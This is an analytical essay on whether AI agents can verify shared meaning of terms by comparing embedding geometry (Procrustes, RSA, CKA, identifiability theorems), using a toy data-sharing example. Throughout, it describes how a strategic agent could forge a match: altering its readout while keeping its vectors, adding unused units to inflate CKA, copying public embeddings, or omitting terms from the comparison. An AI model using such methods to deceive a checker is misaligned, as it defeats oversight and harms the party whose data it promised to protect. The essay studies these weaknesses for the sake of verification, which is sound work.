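# Whether a strategic agent could distort its embedding geometry to fake agreement on what a term means

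## How one agent can check another's terms by comparing vectors

AI models represent words, sentences, images and other items as embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that gives an item a position in a space of many dimensions. The geometry of a set of embeddings is the pattern of distances and angles among them. Models that different developers train separately assign quite different numbers to the same word, but their geometries tend to be similar, and researchers have used this similarity to translate between languages and between models. Two AI agents could also use it to check whether they understand each other. If the patterns around two terms match, the agents would infer that the terms mean the same thing. Such a test is a structural check. It supports a term correspondence, which is the claim that a term of one agent means the same as a given term of the other.

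The inference is riskier when one agent gains from a misunderstanding. An agent that has promised not to share a customer's data, but would profit from sharing some of it, has an incentive to make the check show agreement whatever the agent means by "share". Whether it can do so depends on what the check measures and how much of the evidence the agent supplies.

Agents need some way to compare terms. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a paper on agent communication protocols, separates the delivery and format of a message from a semantic layer, which has to reconcile differing vocabularies so that equivalent concepts mean the same to sender and receiver. This can fail even when neither agent intends to deceive. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) imagine a policy agent that tells an execution agent to flag "high-risk" cases.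 If the first counts any concern as high risk and the second counts only severe ones, the system misses real threats while both agents operate as if they were enforcing the same policy. Even agents that start from the same model can come to use terms differently through fine-tuning, different instructions or separate updates.

The idea of inferring shared meaning from shared structure is older than neural networks. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace the problem to John Locke, who considered whether one could ever find out that two people experience colours differently. Psychologists later compared people's similarity judgements instead of their private experiences. If two people judge the same pairs of colours to be similar, their colour spaces have the same shape. In 2002 Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky went further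 and matched concepts across two systems from the relations within each, without a list of known matches to start from.

### A five-word vocabulary

Word vectors get their geometry from how words are used. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) explain in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* that the usual training methods rely on the observation that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. One popular method in effect compresses a large table of how often words occur near one another, so words with similar surroundings end up close together. The common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

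Two dimensions are enough to show how a check works and how it can mislead, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose agent A entrusts data to agent B, and B promises not to "share" it. A has vectors for five actions on data: store (1, 0), delete (−1, 0), share (0, 1), sell (0.6, 0.8) and free copy (−0.6, 0.8). "Free copy" means giving a copy away at no charge. "Sell" and "free copy" each have a cosine of 0.8 with "share", while "store" and "delete" each have a cosine of 0 with it.

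B reports vectors for the same five terms: store (0, 1), delete (0, −1), share (−1, 0), sell (−0.8, 0.6) and free copy (−0.8, −0.6). None has the same coordinates as A's vector for that term, but each is A's vector rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise.

### Laying one set of vectors over another

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best lays one set of vectors over another. The name comes from the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or cut his victims to fit his bed, a little unfairly, since this version of the method may turn and flip but never stretch. Put B's vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and A's, in the same order, as the columns of Y. The task is to find

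W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ over all W with WᵀW = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and the condition on W restricts it to rotations and reflections. No search is necessary. Expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on W, so the smallest distance goes with the largest value of tr(WᵀYXᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The singular value decomposition factors any square matrix into UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal (rotations or reflections) and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. Applied to YXᵀ, it turns the quantity into tr(VᵀWᵀUΣ), which is largest when VᵀWᵀU is the identity. Hence

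W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = YXᵀ.

For A and B, the matrix YXᵀ has rows (0, 2.72) and (−2.28, 0), and W* has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W* is a quarter turn clockwise that maps each of B's vectors exactly onto A's vector for the same term, so the remaining distance is zero.

The ban on stretching matters for a check because a map free to stretch some directions and squeeze others could force a fit where there was none. An orthogonal map preserves all lengths and angles, as Conneau and colleagues point out, so it cannot remove a real difference between two geometries. Earlier work on translation allowed any linear map, learned from 5,000 known word pairs. Results improved once researchers required the map to be orthogonal, which is some evidence that the spaces of different languages are roughly rotations of one another.

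With the map in hand, A can look terms up. The counterpart of a term s of B is the term t of A whose vector has the highest cosine with s after mapping:

t = argmax cos(Wxₛ, yₜ).

B's "share" maps to (0, 1), where it has a cosine similarity of 1.0 with A's "share" and 0.8 with the next closest terms, "sell" and "free copy". So the lookup pairs B's "share" with A's "share".

In large vocabularies, this rule produces false matches because some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of many others. Conneau and colleagues correct for hubs by doubling the cosine and subtracting, for each of the two words, its average similarity to its closest neighbours in the other language. Even so, in a standard test with vocabularies of 200,000 words, their method found the right Italian translation for only 66.2 percent of English words, and the best method that used a dictionary found it for 63.7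 percent. These errors occurred without any attempt to deceive, so a checker that works with real vocabularies has to tolerate many honest errors, and a dishonest agent can exploit that tolerance.

### Comparing the relations directly

A second family of methods doesn't need a map. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, the analyst builds a table for each system that lists the dissimilarity between every pair of items, then correlates the two tables. In the basic version, described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, each table is square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, and every other entry is the dissimilarity between the activity patterns for two stimuli. According to *Representational geometry*, the method is attractive because nobody has to work out which neuron in one brain corresponds to which unit in another brain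 or in a computer model. Five terms make ten pairs, and A's ten distances are identical to B's, so the correlation is 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities instead and returns a score from 0 to 1. Write X and Y now with one row for each item, and subtract from every column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

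CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two tables of dot products between items, even though it looks like a comparison of dimensions. CKA is therefore the cosine between these two similarity tables, each treated as one long vector, and for A and B it is 1. Other versions replace the dot product with another similarity function, and Kornblith and colleagues found that one common alternative gave similar results in most of their experiments.

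All these measures discard some differences on purpose, since a measure that reacted to every change of coordinates would find no two models alike. The survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sets out which changes affect which measure. The main cases are these:

| Measure | Changes that never affect the result | Changes that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
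| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection | Rescaling all vectors, shifting all vectors, uneven stretching |
| RSA (straight-line distances, rank correlation) | Rotation, reflection, rescaling, shifting, any distortion that keeps the order of the distances | Distortions that reorder the distances |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, rescaling, shifting | Uneven stretching |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (cosine) | Rotation, reflection, rescaling, any distortion that keeps each item's set of neighbours | Shifting all vectors, distortions that swap neighbours |

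RSA is a framework that allows different measures of distance and correlation, and its row would change with another choice of either. Users often centre and rescale the vectors before Procrustes alignment so that the result doesn't depend on shifts or overall size.

Kornblith and colleagues proved a limit on measures that also disregard uneven stretching, so long as the stretching can be undone. When a space has at least as many dimensions as there are items to compare, any such measure gives the same score to every set of vectors that has full rank, meaning that no item's vector is a combination of the others'. A checker comparing fifty terms in 300 dimensions would therefore learn nothing from such a measure.

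The remaining measures set different standards for agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank criteria from weakest to strongest, starting with agreement on which items are near each other, then on the order of all distances, and then on the distances themselves. A distortion that changes every distance but keeps their order leaves each item's neighbours in place and can still lower CKA, so the same pair of models can pass one check and fail another. The paper addresses a dispute about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. Much of the evidence for it concerns shared neighbours, and Shi and colleagues consider convergence of the whole geometry an open question. Two honest agents will therefore probably agree more on neighbourhoods than on exact distances, and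 a checker that wants few false alarms will tend to prefer the weaker test.

### Matching without a dictionary

So far A has known which of B's vectors belongs to which word. Agents with private vocabularies may have no such list, but two methods from 2025 can align embeddings using geometry alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, which trains a network to map embeddings of different texts from two models into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. The network learns to produce translated vectors that opposing networks, trained to detect them, can't distinguish from genuine ones. Other training terms penalize round trips that don't end where they began and translations that change the similarities between items. Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025) performs the same task mostly with Procrustes alignment. It groups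 each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by comparing their mutual similarities, fits a rotation to the resulting rough pairs, and refines the fit by repeated lookup. In tests on 20 combinations of source and target model, it picked the right counterpart from 8,192 candidates for 96 to 100 percent of sentences, in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

Results like these are the best reason to take a structural check seriously, because they suggest that models with different designs and training data arrive at closely related geometries. But the results have limits. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on search questions and Wikipedia answers. When they applied it to medical records, the share of correct first choices stayed at 100 percent for some pairs of models but fell to 1 percent for one. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*,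 Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) joined the front of one image classifier to the back of another with a rotation they found from geometry alone. The combined network reached 96.55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 96.79 percent when they used 1,024 known pairs. For more complex spaces, including word embeddings, their method often still needed some known pairs.

They also suspect that symmetry interferes with matching, and the five-word vocabulary is an example. Flipping A's vectors left to right swaps "store" with "delete" and "sell" with "free copy" but leaves the overall pattern unchanged. Without labels, A could not tell whether B's "sell" matches its own "sell" or its own "free copy". The term "share" lies on the axis of the flip, so A would match it correctly either way.

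### The same vectors, a different rule

Once A has the labels back, B has passed every test above with a perfect score. But the two agents apply different rules. A forbids any action whose vector has a cosine of at least 0.7 with "share". B uses the same threshold but measures against the direction (0.6, 0.8) in A's coordinates, which is the vector for "sell".

| Term | A's vector | B's reported vector | Cosine in A's rule | Cosine in B's rule |
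|---|---|---|---|---|
| store | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00, allowed | 0.60, allowed |
| delete | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.00, allowed | −0.60, allowed |
| share | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1.00, forbidden | 0.80, forbidden |
| sell | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.80, forbidden | 1.00, forbidden |
| free copy | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0.80, forbidden | 0.28, allowed |

B will not sell A's data but will hand out free copies. The two rules agree on four terms out of five, including "share" itself, so a casual look at B's conduct might well miss the difference. The gap across the whole plane is wider than one disputed term suggests, because A forbids an arc of about 91 degrees and B allows about 37 of those degrees.

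Each term relates to the other terms in B's vocabulary as its counterpart does in A's, and nothing in the vectors is false. But A and B apply the term being checked to different cases because their readouts differ. The readout is the part of a model that turns an internal vector into an output or an action, and the structural check did not examine it.

Schoenegger and colleagues directly test how each agent uses a term. Their protocol presents both agents with events they can both observe and records whether each agent assents to the term, dissents or stays neutral. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define a term's meaning for an agent as the set of events that prompt its assent and the set that prompt its dissent, so two agents can mean the same thing however different their internal vectors are. In a trial with two fine-tuned language models and six content-moderation terms,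 only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the models to those two terms cut their disagreement from 5.3 to 2.6 percent. Asking A and B whether giving a partner a free copy counts as sharing would immediately expose the difference, provided B answered by the rule it acts on.

### What B controls and what A sees

B is the reporting agent, whose embeddings are being examined and who may have a reason to mislead. The checker is whoever runs the structural check, which here is A but could be a third party. Because today's agents seldom choose their own training, "the reporting agent" also has to include the developer or operator who stands to gain with it. They may choose the training data, which determines the contexts from which a term gets its vector. They may alter the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model, and researchers have already trained networks to hit a chosen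 CKA score. They may report vectors that the agent doesn't use when it acts. They may also have a say in which items the two sides compare, and if "free copy" were left off the list, A and B would agree on every remaining term.

In the basic case, the checker sees only its own vectors and those B reports. It does not see B's weights, training data or readout, or the terms B left out. The problem would change considerably if the checker had more access or could test B's behaviour on probe inputs (inputs the checker chooses).

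How easily B can fake a match also depends on what B knows. If B has seen A's vectors, it can get a perfect score by copying them, rotating them by any angle and sending them back. Even if B hasn't seen them, faking a match may not be hard. If separately trained models share most of their geometry, which is what makes a match informative between honest agents, B could report vectors from a public embedding model, and these should match A's about as well as an honest agent's would.

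B succeeds if its reported vectors score above the checker's threshold, the lookup pairs B's term with A's intended term, and B then acts on a different meaning when doing so benefits it. A high score alone doesn't count as success, since an honest agent gets one too. Acting on a different meaning after failing the check doesn't count either, because A would already have been warned.

A forged match is a correspondence that passes the check because the reporting agent arranged it, while the agent's behaviour follows another meaning. An honest mismatch is a difference in meaning that nobody arranged. The arithmetic cannot distinguish the two, because every number in the table would be the same if B's developer had set the direction of the rule by mistake. But a structural check should catch honest mismatches more often, since many of them start in usage. An agent whose training texts used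 "share" mostly for paid transfers would probably place the word closer to "sell", and the checker would see the difference in the distances. A forger can put the difference where the checker does not look, in the readout or in a term missing from the list. A good record against honest mismatches is therefore weak evidence that the same check would stop a forged match.

Asking agents how they use a term does not by itself remove the problem. Schoenegger and colleagues assume that agents give verdicts by their real dispositions, and they grant that an adversarial agent could feign agreement to get a term approved and exploit the difference later. That agent would have to recognise the test, keep up the pretence across many events and then switch back. B could pass a structural check by reporting distorted vectors once, without faking a verdict on any case, and go on acting as it always meant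 to.

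## Why matching vectors leave behaviour open

In the five-word vocabulary, agent B had no need to distort anything, because it only had to change its rule. The trick doesn't depend on having five words or two dimensions, and the argument behind it has only three premises:

1. A model is an encoder f, which turns an input x into a vector f(x), followed by a readout g, which turns that vector into an output g(f(x)).

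2. A structural check computes its score from the vectors f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on, and from nothing else.

3. The readout can change while the encoder stays fixed.

If B keeps f but replaces g with another readout g′, the vectors and the score stay the same. The score is therefore no evidence about which readout B uses, unless something outside the check links the score to the readout.

Five terms, each either allowed or forbidden, make 32 possible policies. A readout that draws one straight line through the plane and forbids everything on one side can produce 22 of them, because A's five vectors lie on a circle and a line can cut off any run of neighbours. Higher dimensions can remove this restriction. Fifty vectors in 300 dimensions will normally be linearly independent, so a linear readout can produce any of the 2⁵⁰ possible verdict patterns, about a thousand trillion. All of these patterns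 get the same structural score because the vectors are the same.

The first premise slightly favours the checker by assuming that the reported vectors are the ones the readout uses. Language models usually have one table of vectors for input tokens (words or pieces of words) and another, the unembeddings, for scoring possible output tokens, though some use a single table for both. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's two vectors in several models with separate tables and found them largely at right angles. The patterns of similarity within the two tables also differed noticeably. An agent could therefore honestly report its input vector for "share" but reveal little about the vector that governs when it produces the word.

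Conversely, two agents can behave identically even though their geometries don't match. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix Q changes the geometry, but the output stays the same if the next layer begins by multiplying by Q⁻¹. This is mainly a source of false alarms, since a forger needs the same geometry with a different function. But it could also help a forger that has to hand over its working vectors, because the forger could reshape them towards A's without giving up its own policy.

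### Hidden layers in the shape of an elephant

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom there is in both directions. They studied a network with two layers and no nonlinearity,

ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where W₁ is the encoder, W₂ the readout and W₁x the hidden vector. So simple a network allows exact answers. As long as the hidden layer is wide enough, training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a whole continuum of weights fits the training data equally well. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all of these solutions, whatever method finds them.

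They then compared the hidden vectors in different parts of this set. The hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement if the weights only have to fit the data, or if the product W₂W₁ must also be as small as possible. If the network instead minimises the combined size of its hidden vectors and readout weights, or of its two weight matrices, the training data determine a unique table of similarities among the inputs, and the hidden vectors can vary only by rotation and reflection.

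Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the network links items to their places in a hierarchy. Each item enters as a random vector, and the correct output lists the nodes it falls under. They picked a solution whose hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but its similarity table shows no trace of the hierarchy.

They also moved networks at random through the set of solutions and compared hidden layers between pairs that computed the same function and pairs that did not. How well linear regression predicted one layer from another depended mainly on which requirements the two networks met. Computing the same function raised the score only slightly on average. Between networks free to take any arrangement, RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

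This freedom also exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The researchers then reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted label of every training image the same. Predictions on new images could still change. Other edits preserve the network's output on every input, such as multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, splitting a unit into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, or adding units whose outgoing weights are zero. The researchers also produced a similarity table unrelated to the task using only edits that kept the input-output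 map exactly the same.

The elephants show that a function can survive a change of geometry. A forger mainly needs the reverse, and Braun and colleagues also conclude that this is possible, since a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while the representation stays the same. The units with no outgoing weight suggest a way to forge a match while reporting only genuine vectors. B could add units that reproduce A's geometry and feed into nothing. If the added units' centred similarity table is as large overall as that of B's working units, and B then doubles the scale of the added units, linear CKA between B's full hidden layer and A's is at least 4/√17, or 0.97, even if B's working units have nothing in common with A's. At triple the scale, the score is at least 0.99. B's decisions would still depend entirely on its working units, which contribute least to the score.

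### What noise penalises

Such constructions might be too fragile to be practical. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would force a network into a geometry that reflects its task, and found that neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs does so. Input noise adds an error that depends only on the size of the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every network that computes the same function.

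Noise in the weights does restrict it. If random errors with mean zero disturb both weight matrices, the expected loss over P inputs is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P,

where the columns of X are the inputs, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and c doesn't depend on which solution the network uses. (The noise levels in the two layers are scaled to keep the formula simple.) Errors in the readout weights are multiplied by the hidden vectors, so they do more damage when those vectors are long. Errors in the encoder pass through the readout, so large readout weights amplify them. The only solutions that minimise the loss are those with the smallest combined size of hidden vectors and readout weights, and their similarity table is unique. In the MNIST network, rescaled, added and duplicated units all made accuracy fall faster under weight noise, although duplication did less harm because the noise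 partly averaged out.

A network that should return the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged shows how large the penalty can be. If both weight matrices are the identity, the squared entries of the hidden vectors add up to 2 and those of the readout weights add up to 2, for a sum of 4. Stretching the first hidden direction tenfold and shrinking its readout weight tenfold leaves the network's answers the same, but the hidden vectors now contribute 100 + 1 and the readout weights 0.01 + 1. The sum rises to 102.01, more than 25 times its original value.

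If we restore the ordinary geometry and swap the outputs, so that the network answers (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), it gets every case wrong, but the sum is 4 again. In general, the sum stays the same when the readout swaps or rotates the outputs. Such a change affects only one factor in the singular value decomposition of the correct outputs, and Braun and colleagues' formula for the similarity table uses the other two. Noise in the weights therefore penalises strange geometry, but not a network that attaches the wrong outputs to a normal geometry.

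B's rule incurs the same light penalty as A's. The directions in the two rules, (0, 1) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B, both have length 1, so over the same five vectors the sum is 5 + 1 = 6 for both agents.

B's rule might favour a different geometry from A's, and it would if each network computed nothing but its rule. A network trained only to output the cosine in its rule would minimise its noise penalty by keeping just that one number for each term. The linear CKA between A's and B's hidden layers would then be about 0.38, low enough for any sensible checker to notice. But working agents use their vectors for many purposes. If each network must also output the two coordinates of every term, as a stand-in for its other uses of the vocabulary, changing one rule barely changes the vectors, and the CKA between the two geometries that minimise the noise penalty is about 0.99.

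The theorem covers two-layer linear networks, and the nonlinear experiments used small networks, so the size of the penalty in a large language model is unknown. Whatever its size, the penalty does little to help a checker, because it applies to unusual geometries such as the elephant-shaped one. An agent can avoid it by copying a normal geometry and changing only its readout.

### Whether the whole structure fixes the meaning

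One reply is that the argument is mistaken about what gives terms their meaning. If each of B's terms relates to B's other terms as its counterpart relates to A's other terms, perhaps the two agents have nothing left to disagree about. Philosophers debated a version of this idea in the 1990s, and the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts the debate.

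Paul Churchland proposed that the brain represents things as patterns of activity across its neurons. Each pattern is a position in a many-dimensional space, so one could compare two people's concepts by comparing positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that this gave no workable account of when two people have the same concept. No two people have the same neurons, connections or experiences, so their spaces would never be identical. Laakso and Cottrell proposed comparing the relative positions of items within each space instead. In work published in 2000, they found that neural networks with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units still divided up their spaces in similar ways. Churchland had already welcomed the method in 1998 as a decisive answer, arguing that concepts need only be similar and that similarity of structure is measurable. RSA later developed from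 the same idea.

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that this missed the point. Suppose one person represents dogs as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents them as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. "Dog" has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of dogs differently. A better measure of distance wouldn't help, because distances don't determine what the dimensions stand for.

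This objection gets weaker for honest agents as the vocabulary grows. Two coordinates could match by chance, but it is hard to imagine the relations among thousands of words doing so. Agents that learned from human text also have their words tied to roughly the same world. A strategic agent, however, can create the match deliberately by copying another agent's geometry.

A defender of the structural view could ask for a larger structure, with words such as "permitted" and "breach" added to the list. The distance between "free copy" and "permitted" might then reveal B's real policy. This would be a sensible way to catch an honest mismatch, but B also reports the new vectors, and what B does with "permitted" still depends on a readout. The structure would eventually have to include B's actions, and the checker would then be comparing more than vectors.

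In the same paper's experiments, networks trained on images with a planted cue, in one case a single pixel, learned to classify by the cue alone and failed when it was missing. One experiment compared such networks with the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. When the geometry of the cue was favourable, the networks matched the monkey brain about as well as normally trained networks did. With an unfavourable cue the match was significantly worse, and on images without the cue it was poor in every condition. So a network that relies on a planted cue can have the same measured geometry as one that relies on the object itself. The experimenters were not trying to deceive anyone, but a dishonest developer could choose the cue's geometry just as they did. The poor match on images without the cue also shows that the match depended on which images the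 comparison used.

### From behaviour back to vectors

Some mathematical results seem to tie vectors and behaviour together after all. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered models that choose an output y for an input x with probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. In a language model, f(x) is the vector for the text so far and g(y) is the unembedding of a candidate next token. The family includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models give the same probabilities everywhere, their vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map.

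The proof starts with the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of two outputs, a and b. The denominators cancel, leaving (g(a) − g(b))·f(x), so two models with equal probabilities must agree on this number. For as many pairs of outputs as the vectors have dimensions, the differences g(a) − g(b) form the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input x. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The matrices can be invertible only if there are more outputs than dimensions, a condition language models easily meet. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than its vectors have dimensions.

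By the theorem, if two models behave the same way, a linear map relates their vectors. A structural check has to reason in the other direction, from vectors to behaviour. If no linear map relates the two models' vectors, their behaviour differs somewhere. But finding such a map shows nothing about behaviour, because f can match perfectly whatever g is.

Even a failed match is hard to interpret, because the map in the theorem may stretch some directions more than others. Uneven stretching affects both Procrustes distance and linear CKA, so two agents with exactly the same behaviour can get a mediocre score.

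Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) state in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that two models behave identically if and only if a single matrix A relates their vectors. The text vectors must satisfy f = Af′, and the output vectors, measured from a common reference output, must be related by the inverse transpose of A. A checker that had both tables, and knew that B computed its outputs from them by the formula, could therefore establish B's behaviour from the vectors alone.

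A checker comparing two agents' vectors would have to fit the request table and the output table with the same map. Suppose agent A chooses between "allow", with output vector (1, 0), and "refuse", with (−1, 0). Agent B has the same request vectors but swaps the two output vectors. Each table matches perfectly when aligned separately, because the request vectors are identical and B's output vectors are A's rotated by 180 degrees. But for a request at (1, 0), A allows with probability 0.88 and B with probability 0.12. No single rotation fits both tables, so a checker that aligned them separately would miss this difference.

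Real models never behave in exactly the same way, and the theorem does not generally hold when their behaviour differs slightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, measured the difference in behaviour by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are equal. They built pairs of models in which each label's output vector points in its own direction and the inputs with that label cluster around it. The second model has the same directions and clusters, but shuffles which label each belongs to. As the output vectors get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the right label and differ only in how they divide the tiny remainder among the wrong ones. When the length was raised from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean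 canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened without deliberate construction when the researchers trained image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee equal geometry. The models' outputs were not especially close, with a divergence of about 1.1, so the claim about nearly equal outputs rests on the constructed pairs.

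The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues proves that a small distance between models' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, does guarantee nearly linearly related vectors. KL divergence limits the logit distance only if no output's probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

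A forger who can query A but not see its vectors may therefore be unable to reproduce them just by imitating A's outputs. Training a copy to imitate a model's outputs usually means minimising KL divergence. In image experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that copies trained this way preserved less of the original's geometry than copies trained to match its logits.

All of these theorems concern the final layer, where a dot product turns vectors into scores. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers. If training determines a model's outputs, then two training runs have nearly the same vectors at an earlier layer, up to rotation, reflection and shift, provided the later layers roughly preserve distances. The permitted error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the later layers may stretch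 or shrink distances locally by a factor of at most 1 + L. The root is 0.14 when that limit is one percent and 9.9 when it is tenfold. According to the paper, the condition is hard to test in practice, although many common training techniques push networks towards it.

The result helps explain why separate training runs produce similar geometries in honest agents. A checker can't use it to draw conclusions about B's readout, because it assumes that both networks reached the best possible performance on the same training objective, and an agent with a different policy has, in effect, been trained for something else.

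### What a fresh decoder could extract

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) conclude in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. This appears to contradict the whole argument. If "functional similarity" meant that two models behave alike, a good enough structural match would guarantee that they do.

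Almudévar and Ortega define functional similarity differently. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. They note that the models' existing readouts can still make different predictions, though perfect readouts, able to extract all the available information, would make the same ones. This definition makes the result close to self-evident, because two sets of vectors that carry the same information about the input also carry the same information about anything one can compute from it.

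Following the definition, Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. For each pair, they trained a small adapter to feed one model's vectors into the other's readout, then divided the resulting accuracy by the readout's accuracy on its own model's vectors. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95. High ratios were also common at low similarity, so they call similarity unnecessary for a high ratio.

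This procedure can't detect an altered readout. Suppose A and B have identical vectors but B's readout swaps two labels. Each readout gives the same results with either model's vectors, including B's mistakes, so the ratio is 1 in both directions. The combined score is perfect, although the two models disagree on every example of the swapped labels. In another experiment the researchers froze the encoders and trained a new readout for broader categories, which again measures what someone could extract from the vectors. This isn't a flaw in the study, which set out to compare representations. The study covered only image classifiers trained on labelled data, and Almudévar and Ortega leave language models as an open question.

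Language models may also match almost automatically in the purely informational sense. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models of the usual kind are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different hidden states. The proof treats activations as real numbers, while computers round them. But if the hidden state in principle preserves the whole prompt, any two such models carry the same information about the prompt, whatever policies they follow.

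Geometric scores are more demanding than that, because they depend on how easily a simple readout could extract the information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows this exactly for linear CKA. The score measures how well the outputs of two linear readouts agree when each is the best fit from one model's vectors to the same target, such as a yes-or-no label for each item. This agreement is averaged over random targets and normalised, with a penalty on large readout weights.

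So a high CKA does give some information about function. If A trained a new readout for "share" on B's vectors, it would probably get a rule much like its own. But the calculation doesn't use B's actual readout. The average over targets can also hide a poor result on the one target that matters, and Harvey and colleagues show how to compute the best and worst cases. A checker worried about a single term could compare readouts for that target directly, which would be a sharper test of the vectors. A and B would still get a perfect score on that test, because their vectors are identical up to rotation.

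### Geometry shaped by the task

Ordinary training from small random weights tends to give a network a geometry that reflects its task. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for small weights, or for robustness to noise in them, may be the reason. We can therefore reasonably hope that an honest agent with a different policy will develop visibly different vectors if its training texts used a word differently throughout. There is much less reason to hope for this when the difference is narrow, for reasons suggested by experiments on which features networks represent most strongly.

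Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent facts about a string of 32 binary digits. The easy fact was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new strings, and both mattered equally to the output. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Representation biases*, that the easy fact accounted for more than half of the variation in the vectors just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 percent. Teaching the hard fact first narrowed this gap but did not close it.

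Measures such as RSA and CKA give most weight to whatever varies most. In the comparisons the 2025 paper describes, a network that had learned both an easy fact and a hard one looked very similar to a network that had learned only the easy fact, and very different from one that had learned only the hard fact. Some networks trained only on hard tasks even looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like others trained on the same hard tasks. A checker could therefore see close agreement between an agent that respects a difficult distinction and one that ignores it.

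Whether a free copy counts as sharing may be such a distinction. It is narrower than the difference between storing and deleting, and probably appears less often in training text. If it has only a small effect on the geometry, B could get it wrong in both its vectors and its readout and still score well. The experiments used artificial tasks, and the researchers caution that architecture and training method can shift or even reverse the bias. But they found the same general pattern in several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in current language models.

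The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues also describes a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted value, and anyone with the key can decrypt it to get the result that the ordinary calculation would have reached at that step. In principle, then, a system can carry out any computation over internal states designed to be unreadable, so how its states look has no necessary connection to what it does with them.

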